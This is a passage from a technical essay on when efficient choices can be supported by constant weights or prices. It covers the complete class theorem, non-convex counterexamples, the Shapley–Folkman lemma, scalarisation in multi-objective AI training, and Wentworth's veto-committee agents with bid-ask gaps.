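Requiring positive weights would exclude some efficient choices. Suppose saving L lives costs L² million dollars, where a fractional L means a chance of saving someone. A hospital that spends nothing is efficient, because saving more lives would cost money. But at any positive price of p million dollars per life, it would do better to save p/2 lives, so only a price of zero supports spending nothing.

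So on a convex set, every option that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is efficient, but an efficient option may maximize only sums in which some weights are zero. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every efficient option is the limit of a series of options that each maximize a sum with strictly positive weights. With three or more respects, however, such a series can also end at a dominated option. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that the efficient options are exactly those an agent can choose by maximizing in rounds. The agent maximizes one weighted sum, breaks any ties with another, and so on, until the last round gives every respect a positive weight. The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024), shows that one round is enough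 if weights can be infinitely small but not zero.

These complications disappear when the option set has flat sides and sharp corners, like the set for the hospital with three programmes. Such a set has only finitely many faces, and the options with strictly positive supporting weights make up some of them, each including its own edges and corners. A series of these options therefore can't approach an option that lacks such weights. By the 1953 theorem, every efficient option then has strictly positive supporting weights, so on a set of this kind an option is efficient if and only if it has them.

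### Prices for goods and for values

The second welfare theorem in economics uses the same mathematics, with the prices of goods as the weights. Suppose people have divided up some goods so that no other division would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Under certain conditions, mainly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, there are prices at which nobody wants to trade. Che and colleagues prove a version in which all the prices are positive, even if some people own none of some goods.

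*A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) applies the result to one person who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. Nisan credits the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. The options are policies for the rest of one's life, and each policy has an expected amount of each value. Choosing between two policies at random today is also a policy, and its expected amounts are averages of theirs, so the option set is convex. An efficient policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the values. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two values, such as the number of dollars an hour of one's time is worth.

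In the comments, Wei Dai and others objected that the weights may change with the set of available options. Suppose an agent divides benefits between two people and always picks the division with the highest product, a standard rule in bargaining theory. If it has 10 points to divide, it gives each person 5, which equal weights support. Now suppose it has 20 units of a resource, and each point takes one unit for the first person but two for the second. It gives the first person 10 points and the second 5. The second person's weight must be twice the first's to support this choice, since with equal weights the agent would have given the first person 20 points and the second none. Both choices are efficient, but no fixed weights support both.

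One reply in the same discussion was to evaluate the agent's whole policy before it knows which choice it will face. If the two choices are equally likely, the bargaining rule gives the first person 7.5 points on average and the second person 5. An agent with fixed weights of 1 and 1.5 would give the second person all 10 points in one case and the first person all 20 in the other. The averages are then 10 and 5, so the bargaining rule wastes an average of 2.5 points that the first person could have had. An agent that is efficient in this wider sense has a single set of weights for all its choices, while efficiency in each choice separately only guarantees weights for that choice. But the agent must leave one person with nothing in each case to get the better averages, and Wei Dai pointed out that the weights still depend on how likely it considers each choice.

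### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says he does not know how to reduce Wald's complete class theorem to a simple demonstration. For finite problems, the theorem is the same result about supporting weights, with states of the world in place of lives and money. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the proof in steps that readers can work through with a small example.

The state of the world is something the agent doesn't know, such as whether it will rain. The agent makes an observation, here a forecast that is right 80% of the time whatever the weather, and then chooses an action. Each action has a loss in each state. Say that carrying an umbrella costs 2 in any weather, while going without costs 10 if it rains and nothing if it's dry. A decision rule specifies an action for each observation. There are four rules, and each has an average loss in each state:

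| Rule | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it's dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Follow the forecast | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Never take the umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 8.4 | 1.6 |

If it rains, for instance, an agent that follows the forecast has the umbrella 80% of the time and gets wet 20% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, because its loss is lower in both states. Of the three remaining rules, including following the forecast, none dominates another.

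The agent may also choose a rule at random. If it tosses a fair coin between always and never taking the umbrella, its average losses are 6 and 1. Random choices like this can produce any weighted average of the four points, so the set of possible losses is convex. An agent that tosses the coin is wasteful even though it isn't being pumped, because following the forecast would give it a lower average loss in both states.

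Because the set is convex, every undominated rule has supporting weights, one for each state. Since losses are bad, the rule now has the lowest weighted sum instead of the highest. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, and they have the form of probabilities. If π is the weight on rain, the weighted sum is

π × (loss if it rains) + (1 − π) × (loss if it's dry)

This is also the expected loss of an agent whose prior probability of rain, before it hears the forecast, is π. Always taking the umbrella has the lowest expected loss if π is at least 50%. Following the forecast is best if π is between about 6% and 50%, and never taking the umbrella is best if π is below about 6%. At exactly 50%, the first two policies tie, and so does any random mixture of them.

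Rougier also proves that an agent can find the best decision rule one observation at a time, by updating its prior with Bayes's rule and picking the action with the lowest expected loss. Here the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 20%, because at 20% the expected loss from going without it (0.2 × 10) equals the loss of 2 from carrying it. An agent with a prior of 30% raises it to about 63% after a forecast of rain and lowers it to about 10% after a dry forecast, so it takes the umbrella only when rain is forecast. The theorem therefore covers how an agent responds to evidence as well as how it weighs losses.

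If there are finitely many states, actions and possible observations, the set of losses has flat sides and sharp corners, so a rule is undominated if and only if it minimizes expected loss for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, had already studied problems with finitely many states and decisions. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018), a post that recommends the theorem as a foundation for decision theory, requires only "some prior". That prior could give some states zero probability, so the condition allows some dominated rules. Suppose the agent could also buy a new umbrella, at a loss of 2 if it rains and 3 if it's dry. An agent certain of rain would find this as good as taking the old umbrella, even though the old umbrella is better if it's dry and no worse if it rains.

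With infinitely many actions, an undominated rule may not be optimal under any strictly positive prior. A commenter on Demski's post gave the example of forecasting a coin toss. Suppose the agent states a probability p of heads, and its loss is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always stating zero is undominated, because no other forecast has zero loss on tails. But an agent that gave heads any positive probability would expect a lower loss from stating that probability. If the agent could only state whole percentages, this problem would go away, because zero would be the best forecast for any probability of heads below 0.5%.

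In still larger problems, some undominated rules don't minimize expected loss for any ordinary prior, with or without zeros. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the match between undominated rules and priors by letting a prior give some states infinitely small probabilities. In the coin example, an infinitely small probability of heads makes zero better than every other ordinary forecast. No real agent has infinitely many actions, so the failure of ordinary priors in these problems matters less in practice than the assumptions that even the finite theorem requires.

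### What the theorem takes as given

The losses are an input to the theorem, so the agent must already have a number for every result in every state. Those numbers rank all the possible results within any one state, which is the completeness assumption that Thornley (2023) objected to in *There are no coherence theorems*.

The theorem also assumes that the agent judges a lottery by its average. Demski's example has two possible worlds and three actions, this time scored so that higher is better. The safe action is worth 2 in both worlds. One risky action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the other is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither risky action dominates the safe one, but a fair coin toss between them does, because it is worth 5.5 on average in each world.

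If the scores are dollars, a cautious person might reasonably prefer a sure $2 to an even chance of $1 or $10. The coin toss is an improvement only if the scores measure how the agent feels about risk, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do. But then the agent is already an expected utility maximizer for coins and dice, and the theorem extends this to uncertainty about the state of the world. This is a real extension, but a much weaker result than deriving expected utility from a dislike of waste.

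The prior needn't match the agent's beliefs. An agent might be 90% sure it will rain but never take an umbrella. Its rule is undominated because no other rule has zero loss in dry weather, and under the theorem it acts as if the chance of rain were 6% or less. By its own beliefs, its expected loss is 9, when it could have been 2. So an agent can avoid dominated rules without acting on its beliefs. The weight on a state also combines the state's probability with the scale of the losses there, just as the farmer's price for a drought ticket combined the chance of drought with the value of a dollar.

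How much the theorem rules out depends on the list of states. A rule that is the unique best in one state is undominated whatever it does in the others, so with enough strange states almost any behaviour is undominated. For example, if the list includes a state in which a billionaire rewards people who get soaked on purpose, refusing umbrellas is undominated even if dry weather is no longer on the list.

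An agent can know that its rule is wasteful without knowing which rule would improve on it. Rougier warns that an undominated rule doesn't necessarily dominate every dominated one. The coin-tosser loses 6 in wet weather and 1 in dry. If it switches to always taking the umbrella, which is an undominated rule, its loss in dry weather rises from 1 to 2. To improve in both states, it has to find a rule such as following the forecast. Finding one may be hard, and the definition of dominance doesn't account for the effort of searching. Statisticians knowingly use some rules that may be dominated.

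### Is it a better foundation than a money pump?

Demski thinks so. Money pumps and betting arguments concern how an agent would do in hypothetical games against someone who wants its money. Demski argues that an agent that cares only about results has no reason to change its actual decisions because of a thought experiment. The complete class theorem is about a decision the agent faces. It also lets us point out a mistake by offering the agent something better, whereas a money pump makes the same point by exploiting the agent.

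This argument is strong because the coin-tosser gets wet more often than it needs to whether or not anyone is trying to cheat it. But the argument still relies on the assumptions about scores and averages, and Demski only sketches a way to remove them. His sketch counts the results of coin tosses as part of the state of the world, then derives the scores from Marcus Pivato's theorem about separable preferences. Roughly, preferences are separable if what the agent gets in some states doesn't affect how it ranks results in the others.

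However, treating the coin's result as part of the state of the world weakens the argument from dominance. In the example with two worlds, the coin toss now gives 1 in some states where the safe action gives 2, so the toss no longer dominates the safe action. Averaging over the coin's results therefore needs another justification. Demski expects the independence condition to follow from avoiding dominated rules, but the post doesn't contain the full proof.

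An argument from small trade-offs can be made without coin tosses or scores. Suppose a hospital is preparing for a winter that may be mild or severe. One department moves some money so that it will save one more patient in a severe winter and three fewer in a mild one. Another moves money so that it will save one fewer in a severe winter and two more in a mild one. Together they will save the same number of patients as before in a severe winter and one fewer in a mild one. To avoid such losses, both departments must trade severe-winter patients against mild-winter patients at the same rate. This rate works like a ratio of probabilities, as with de Finetti's prices for bets, but the only assumption about value is that saving more patients is better in either winter.

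This repeats the hospital argument with kinds of winter in place of lives and money. The rate applies to small changes from where the hospital is now and may shift as its plans change, so it doesn't give a complete utility function. The argument also assumes that both departments could have made small adjustments in either direction. Within those limits, it is the most direct way to derive something like a probability from the requirement to avoid waste.

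A different route appears in Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a post of 9 August that summarizes a paper the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988 under the same title. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Hammond called it very good. Despite the similar title to Demski's post, Hammond's theorems aren't about dominated rules. They concern an agent that faces decision trees, in which some branches are its own choices and others are matters of chance. At every choice, a rule names at least one acceptable option. Hammond's three main premises are:

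- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences available, the rule must lead to the same ones in both.
- What is acceptable at a choice doesn't depend on how the agent got there.
- The rule covers every possible finite tree.

These hold if and only if the agent acts on rankings that are complete and transitive and that satisfy both independence and a condition on results that are the same in several states. If acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximizes expected utility.

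In the comments, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that being able to describe behaviour with a complete ranking is different from having a reason to form one when deliberating. Grilo agreed. If a rule accepts either of two options, under the theorem they are equally good, but an agent that couldn't compare them and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way.

That is right for a single pair of options, but the two cases can differ once there is a third. Suppose an agent can't compare jobs A and B, and still can't when A comes with a $100 bonus. It turns down A with the bonus to choose between plain A and B. If either would be acceptable in a fresh choice, Hammond's second premise makes plain A acceptable here too, and the agent could end up $100 worse off than necessary. An agent that remembers the bonus can avoid this by taking B. It violates the premise, because its choice depends on the offer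 it turned down, but it wastes nothing. Hammond's premises therefore rule out some agents that waste nothing, so a case for the premises has to rest on something other than avoiding waste.

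## Counterexamples: efficient choices that no set of prices supports

The theorem on supporting weights assumes a convex option set, and without that assumption it can fail with as few as three options. Suppose an aid agency can either send a lorry with 10 tonnes of food to one of two villages, or send each village a van with 4 tonnes. The options, in tonnes for the first and second village, are (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-efficient.

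Now give the first village's food a weight of w and the second's a weight of 1 − w. The scores are:

- (10,0): 10w
- (0,10): 10(1 − w)
- (4,4): 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. One of the lorry options therefore beats the vans, whatever the weights. An agency that sends the vans wastes nothing, but no fixed rate of exchange between the two villages' food would make the vans its best choice.

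On a chart, (4,4) lies below the straight line joining the other two options, which passes through (5,5). If each van held 6 tonnes, sending the vans would give (6,6), which is above the line, and equal weights would support that choice. The agency could have the same priorities with either size of van.

### Projects that can't be split

A hospital that must fund each project in full or not at all has the same problem. Say it has $10 million and three possible projects. Project A costs $6 million and saves 7 lives, while B and C each cost $5 million and save 5 lives.

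| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| B or C alone | 5 | 5 |
| A alone | 6 | 7 |
| B and C | 10 | 10 |
| A and one other | 11 | 12 |
| All three | 16 | 17 |

The best plan the hospital can afford is B and C. But if it had a single price of p million dollars per life, it would fund a project only when the lives saved were worth at least the cost, and refuse it only when they were worth no more than the cost. Its choices would then require:

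- Funding B and C: 5p ≥ 5, so p ≥ 1
- Refusing A: 7p ≤ 6, so p ≤ 6/7, or about 0.86

No price meets both conditions. The hospital pays $1 million per life for B and C while refusing A, which saves lives at about $857,000 each. It also passes up a swap of B for A that would save two more lives for an extra $1 million. The hospital doesn't have that million, so it can't make the swap, even though its choices look like the sort of mismatch that Yudkowsky's hospital argument treats as waste.

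A price can still pick out the plan if the hospital compares only plans that fit its $10 million budget. Funding B and C is then the best plan at any price of at least $1.33 million per life, because it saves three more lives than A, and those lives are worth the extra $4 million. But A is also worth funding at that price, and only the budget stops the hospital from funding all three projects. So a manager can use the price to rank whole plans within the budget, but not to decide which projects to accept one at a time.

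Small changes in the budget can also make an efficient hospital's choices look inconsistent. With $9 million it funds A, with $10 million it funds B and C instead, and with $11 million it funds A and one of the other two. Someone who tried to work out its price per life from these decisions would get contradictory answers, even though the hospital saved as many lives as it could each time.

### Tossing a coin

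The usual repair is to let the agent choose at random. If the agency tosses a fair coin to decide where the lorry goes, each village gets 5 tonnes on average, which is better for both than 4 tonnes each. Allowing all lotteries over the options makes the set of average outcomes convex. Che and colleagues assume a convex set throughout, and they consider the assumption mild when, for example, all lotteries over outcomes are available.

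For the hospital, a lottery could have a 60% chance of "A alone" and a 40% chance of "all three". The averages are

cost: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 16 = $10 million

lives: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 17 = 11

The lottery saves one more life on average than choosing B and C together, for the same average cost. At a price of $1 million per life, the lottery ties with A alone and with all three, and each of these options beats B and C. So the lottery has a supporting price, but choosing B and C together doesn't.

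However, the hospital must find $16 million if the lottery selects "all three". Another lottery, with a 20% chance of A alone and an 80% chance of A and B, has the same averages and never costs more than $11 million, but that is still over budget. None of the plans within budget saves more than 10 lives, so no lottery over them can average more than 10. The repair therefore can't work without credit or insurance.

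An insurer could take the $4 million left over when A alone comes up and pay the missing $6 million when all three do. It would break even on average, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6. But it would probably charge a fee, and for each $1 million it charges, the hospital would save one fewer life on average. If the fee is more than $1 million, B and C is the better plan again. An agent that can't borrow, such as an animal living on stored fat or a trader with a hard limit on its account, can't use this arrangement.

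The agent must also judge lotteries by their averages, as in the complete class theorem. But more than half the time, the hospital's lottery saves only 7 people. The agency's coin toss always leaves one village with no food, even though each village gets 5 tonnes on average. An agency that wants both villages to eat this week has a good reason to send the vans instead.

### Many small choices

The second repair uses repeated deliveries instead of a coin. If the agency delivers every week and the food keeps, it can send the lorry to each village in turn. After two weeks each village has 10 tonnes, rather than the 8 it would get from the vans. Always sending the vans is now wasteful, and equal weights support taking turns.

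With an odd number of weeks, an efficient plan can still lack supporting weights. Over three weeks the agency can send the lorry once to each village and the vans once, which gives (14,14). No other plan gives both villages at least as much, but no weights support this plan, because for any weights another plan scores at least 15 and this one scores 14. The shortfall is one tonne after both three weeks and 301 weeks, so it approaches zero as a share of the total.

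The general result is called the Shapley–Folkman lemma. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman worked it out in private correspondence, and Ross Starr first published it in 1969. Suppose an agent makes many separate choices whose results add up to n totals. If it could reach certain totals by mixing options within every choice, it can reach the same totals by mixing options in at most n of the choices and taking a single option in each of the others. The hospital has two totals, lives and money, so it would need to part-fund at most two projects, however many there are.

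Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, give the standard bound that follows. If the options in each choice fit inside a ball of radius R, then the real totals come within

√n × R

of any totals the agent could reach by mixing. The bound doesn't depend on k, so the distance per choice is at most √n × R ÷ k. The same paper uses the duality gap, the difference between the best result the agent can really get and the best that prices seem to promise, as a measure of how far supporting prices fail. In the hospital example, prices promise 11 lives and the hospital can save only 10, so the gap is one life.

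With many copies of A, B and C, and a budget of $10 million for each set of three, the gap shrinks relative to the total number of lives saved. With five sets, the hospital can fund all five A's and four of the other projects for exactly $50 million. This saves 55 lives, or 11 per set, and the gap is zero. A price of $1 million per life supports this plan, though at that price the hospital is indifferent about which of the other projects to fund. With 102 sets, the best plan saves 1,120 lives, compared with the 1,122 implied by prices. The gap never exceeds two lives, however many sets there are.

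The larger hospital also loses very little by following a price mechanically. If it funded every A in its 102 sets and then as many of the others as it could afford, it would save 1,119 lives, one fewer than the best plan. A hospital with only one set that bought the cheapest lives first would fund A, have too little left for anything else, and save 7 people instead of 10. So an agent with many small projects has little to gain from departing from constant prices, while one with a few large projects may have a lot to gain.

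*An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) credits Aubin and Ekeland with showing in 1976 that the average gap per choice shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows, if the number of shared constraints and the size of the dents in each choice stay bounded. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) bases a computational method on a similar bound. If each choice is all or nothing, the total gap may never reach zero, as with the agency's missing tonne. Dey and Xu prove that the total gap also goes to zero if enough of the choices have options that vary smoothly.

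The gap is therefore negligible when no single choice is large compared with the total, only a few shared limits connect the choices, and the agent cares about the totals. If the villages' food spoils after a week, the last condition fails, because each week's delivery to each village matters separately. With two villages, the number of respects n is then twice the number of choices k. The lemma allows mixing in up to n choices, so it no longer limits how much mixing the agency would need. Taking turns would leave one village hungry every week, so the vans would be a sensible choice every time.

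### Scoring rules without constant prices

An agency that always sends the vans may still be maximizing something. One rule that picks them is weighted Chebyshev scoring. The agent sets an ideal level z_i for each respect i, multiplies its shortfall in each respect by a weight, and looks only at the worst:

score(x) = the largest of w_i(z_i − x_i)

It then picks the option with the lowest score. With an ideal of 10 tonnes for each village and weights of 1, both lorry options score 10 and the vans score 6. The product rule from bargaining theory also picks the vans, because 4 × 4 is more than 10 × 0.

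Chebyshev scoring can pick out any efficient option, dents or no dents. Choose ideal levels above what the option x achieves, and set each weight to

w_i = 1 ÷ (z_i − x_i)

All of x's weighted shortfalls are then exactly 1. An option with a lower score would have a smaller shortfall in every respect, so it would dominate x, which is impossible if x is efficient. An efficient option can still tie with an option it dominates, so the agent needs a second rule to break ties.

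The agency now has a function to maximize (the negative of its score) but no constant prices, because the exchange rate between the villages depends on how much each already has. At (4,4), an extra tonne for the first village alone leaves the score at 6, since the second village is still 6 tonnes short. At (4,6), the same tonne lowers the score from 6 to 5.

If the ideal levels and weights stay fixed, the agent ranks all results consistently and never prefers less of everything. This is a substantive claim, because some behaviour fits no such ranking. For example, the agent might instead take the best level on offer in each respect as its ideal. With weights of 1, it then picks (6,3) over (3,5). If (0,9) becomes available too, the ideal for the second respect rises from 5 to 9 and the agent switches to (3,5). Each choice is efficient, but no single ranking produces both.

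Lotteries complicate the rule further. The agency could score the average delivery from the coin toss, which gives 5, better than the vans' 6. Or it could score each possible delivery and then average the scores, which gives 10, much worse than the vans. Both methods appear in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025). The first suits a commuter who wants a good journey time over many days, and the second suits patients choosing a treatment, since each gets only one outcome. With constant weights, the two methods always agree.

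An agency that scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores is an expected utility maximizer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and it still picks the vans over the lorry and over the coin toss. It can satisfy all four of their conditions without a fixed rate of exchange between the villages. An agency that instead scores the average outcome violates one of the conditions, independence, because it is indifferent between the two lorry options but strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one.

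Che and colleagues use "near" weighted sums to reach every efficient option, but their theorem covers only convex sets, so this method doesn't help with dents. If an agent maximizes in rounds, as they propose, the vans lose in the first round whatever the weights. They also describe functions that take the smallest of several weighted sums, and an agent that maximizes such a function can choose the vans. For example, the smaller of (first village's food − 4) and (second village's food − 4) is 0 for the vans and −4 for either lorry option. Che and colleagues consider these functions further from ordinary weighted sums than their other constructions, partly because they know of no natural axioms that characterize the functions.

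### AI systems with several goals

Researchers who train AI systems for several goals at once have found the same dents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. The simplest way to handle several rewards is to add them up with fixed weights. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that this approach has fundamental limits, and supplied three test problems whose efficient policies were already known.

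For more than a decade, researchers assumed that the set of achievable rewards was irregular in shape. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is convex if the policy may choose its actions at random. Their proof covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, an unlimited number of steps, and rewards that count for less the later they come. Every efficient policy then maximizes some weighted sum of expected rewards. This repair combines the other two, because the policy can randomize again at every step. If later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, good and bad luck may largely even out within a single run.

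The right weights may still be useless for finding the policy. If the agency may toss a biased coin, equal weights support an even chance for each village, but no more than they support any other bias. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the lorry always goes to the first village. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all efficient policies are random, while almost all weights lead to policies with no randomness. They solve this by adding to the reward a curved term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices, so that the best policy shifts gradually as the weights change. The system no longer maximizes only a weighted sum of the original rewards.

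The results from 2008 and 2023 are compatible because they concern different option sets. Ding and colleagues note that some applications allow only policies without randomness, and that fixed weights still miss some efficient policies in those cases. Shah and Jeewa (*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, 2025) compared several algorithms in settings with discrete actions and reported that scoring functions often approximate the efficient set poorly.

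A similar dispute exists in multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that adding up the tasks' errors, together with standard training techniques, matched or outperformed more complicated methods. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) proved that minimizing a weighted sum of the errors can't, in general, reach every efficient result, even in a simple linear network.

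In their network, all the tasks share a layer of q units. If there are at least as many units as tasks, every task can reach its best result at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues analysed the cases of one unit and of one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In these cases, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and a balanced result can sit in the valley where the surfaces meet. Weighted sums miss it for the same reason that they miss the vans.

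The paper also gives exact conditions under which weighted sums can reach every efficient choice. With one shared unit, they can do so exactly when flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. If the predictions are random, the probability that this condition holds falls exponentially with roughly the square of the number of tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested this on data about the forces in a robot, using three tasks that fail the condition. With 100,000 random sets of weights, the trained networks tended to do well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two specialized training methods found balanced efficient results that none of the weightings had reached. Choosing at random between two trained networks would also give balanced results, they note, but only for average errors.

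These findings are compatible with those of Kurin and colleagues, because a sum can lead to a good result without being able to reach every efficient one, and a large enough network has no conflict between tasks. They contrast more sharply with *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem*, which found that the gap vanishes as the number of tasks grows. The tasks in that result are only loosely linked, whereas all the tasks in Hu and colleagues' network need the same few units, so adding tasks makes it less likely that weights can reach every efficient result. Having many goals therefore brings an agent closer to constant prices only if the goals don't all depend on the same scarce resource.

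Some researchers have responded by giving up constant weights. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds weighted Chebyshev scoring to a standard learning method so that it can explore trade-offs that weighted sums miss.

But rules of this kind can be fragile. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that must reach a threshold on one goal before it considers another. One action gives (10,5), which meets the threshold, and is worth 5. The other gives (8.5,6), which falls just short, and is worth −94 because of a large penalty. If the agent overestimates 8.5 by half a point, it picks the second action and loses 99 points. With a single reward or constant weights, it could lose no more than the size of its error in the overall score. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent with a threshold rule learned the best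 policy in all 20 runs when its estimates settled down over time, but in only 10 of 20 when they stayed noisy. An agent that has to learn from noisy estimates may therefore do better with constant weights, even where an exact calculation would favour a rule without them.

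## Counterexamples: not losing a resource versus never passing up a gain

An agent can avoid every money pump by being reluctant to trade. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. If it has a pepperoni pizza, it won't swap it for a mushroom one, or vice versa. No series of trades can take this agent through a losing cycle, because any cycle would include a swap it refuses.

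Yet no utility function over toppings and money describes its choices. If pepperoni scored higher than mushroom, the agent would trade mushroom for pepperoni, but it doesn't. The opposite ranking fails for the same reason. If the two scored equally, the agent would swap if offered a penny, but it refuses. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it has no preference between the two toppings and still has none when one gets slightly better.

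The example comes from *Why Subagents?* (2019), where Wentworth points out that a weaker sort of utility function still exists. We can list the pizzas so that each comes after any the agent likes less, and score them by position: plain 1, pepperoni 2, mushroom 3, both 4. The agent never moves to a lower score. But pepperoni could just as well score 3 and mushroom 2, and with either list the agent turns down a swap that would raise its score. The potential function of a non-exploitable agent has the same weakness.

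### Committees with vetoes

Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza, whatever else is on it, and the other wants mushrooms. Both would accept either topping in place of plain cheese, but any swap between pepperoni and mushroom makes one of them worse off, so that member blocks it.

Any preferences without cycles over finitely many outcomes fit a committee of this kind. The smallest such committee has as many members as the preferences' order dimension, which is the smallest number of axes needed to position the outcomes so that the agent prefers y to x exactly when y is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The four pizzas can go at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A single axis isn't enough, because it would rank pepperoni against mushroom or make them equal, so the order dimension is 2.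 If an agent can rank everything, the order dimension is 1, and its one-member committee is an ordinary utility maximizer. If there are ten toppings, and the agent always welcomes each one but never accepts one in exchange for another, the committee needs ten members.

A committee's members may be real, as on a company's board, or only a way of describing one agent's behavior. Wentworth suggests that people are often better described as committees than as single maximizers, because a person's choices seem to depend a lot on how they reached their current situation.

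### The price of refusing

Wentworth later argued about this with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, and they agreed on a small example. An agent with some peppers and mushrooms refuses two trades: one person offers it 1 pepper for 1 mushroom, and someone else offers it 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper. If it had accepted both, it would have the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. Nobody has taken anything from this agent, so it passes the test of non-exploitability, but it fails the stronger test of taking sure gains.

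How much can an agent lose this way? Let A be the most it will pay to move from x to y, and B the least it will accept to move back. The bid-ask gap is B − A. Suppose the agent has one of each and receives two offers, one to swap its x for a y at a price of a, and one to swap its y for an x and receive b. Taking both leaves it with one of each and b − a more money. It refuses both exactly when

a > A and b < B

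and it follows that

b − a < B − A

So any sure gain the agent misses by refusing both offers is smaller than the gap. The missed gain can be arbitrarily close to the gap when both offers fall just short of what the agent would accept, so no smaller upper bound holds.

The non-exploitable pizza agent from the first proof pays at most $2 to swap a pepperoni pizza for an anchovy one and requires at least $2.50 to swap back. Suppose it has one pizza of each kind. If one person offers it an anchovy pizza for its pepperoni plus $2.10, and another offers it a pepperoni pizza plus $2.40 for its anchovy, it refuses both offers and misses the 30 cents it would have gained by accepting them. Each time such a pair of offers comes along, it can miss a gain of any amount below 50 cents.

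An agent with a single price of $2.25 accepts both offers. If the offers were at $2.60 and $2.90, it would refuse the first and accept the second. It would then have two pepperoni pizzas and an extra $2.90, and would value this 35 cents more than one pizza of each kind plus the sure 30 cents. The agent doesn't need to know in either case that a second offer is coming.

This supplies the assumption the first proof lacked. An agent that never refuses both halves of a sure gain can't have a positive gap between any two outcomes, and a non-exploitable agent can't have a negative one. An agent that meets both conditions therefore has no gap, and it trades as if maximizing a potential function plus money, as long as its prices don't depend on its wealth.

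For a committee, the gap measures disagreement. Suppose the two pizza eaters share a purse and care equally about each dollar in it. One values a pepperoni pizza at $2 more than a mushroom pizza, and the other values it at $1 less. The committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni only if it receives at least $1, because the member who prefers mushroom would veto the swap for less. It will swap back only for at least $2. The gap is therefore $3, the difference between the two members' valuations (+$2 and −$1). In a larger committee, it would be the difference between the highest and lowest valuations, so a committee whose members nearly agree forgoes little money through vetoes.

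Uncertainty can also create a gap between an agent's buying and selling prices, even if its preferences are complete. Suppose a dealer thinks that a rare coin is equally likely to be worth $100 or $200. Half of the dealer's visitors know which, and the other half buy or sell at random. A visitor is three times as likely to want to buy the coin if it is worth $200 as if it is worth $100, so an offer to buy raises its expected value to $175. An offer to sell lowers it to $125. A dealer who only wants to maximize average profit should therefore pay at most $125 and charge at least $175.

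Making the two offers in turn distinguishes the dealer from the committee. If a visitor offers to sell a coin for $130, the dealer refuses. If the next visitor offers to buy one for $170, the two offers cancel out as evidence, the dealer's estimate returns to $150, and the dealer sells. The pizza committee learns nothing from its first offer, so it refuses the second as well.

### Markets and their history

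Wentworth's main example of a committee is a financial market. A market is very hard to money-pump because each trader protects their own money, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function over the goods traded.

Soares and Wentworth discussed a market with two traders. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, their utilities are, apart from a change of scale,

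Alice: 2 log p + log m

Bob: log p + 2 log m

Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market that owns 60 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and an outsider wants to buy 10 of the mushrooms. The market will sell them for about 25 peppers if Alice owns nearly everything, but only for about 180 if Bob does. An offer of 100 peppers therefore succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, although the market's total holdings are the same. No utility function over the totals can produce both results.

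You can't always tell who is rich from the market price, either. If Alice has 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Bob has almost nothing, small trades happen at 3 peppers per mushroom. The price is the same if Bob has 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Alice has almost nothing. But an outsider who offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms will succeed in the first case, where Alice needs about 50 peppers to agree, and fail in the second, where Bob needs 90.

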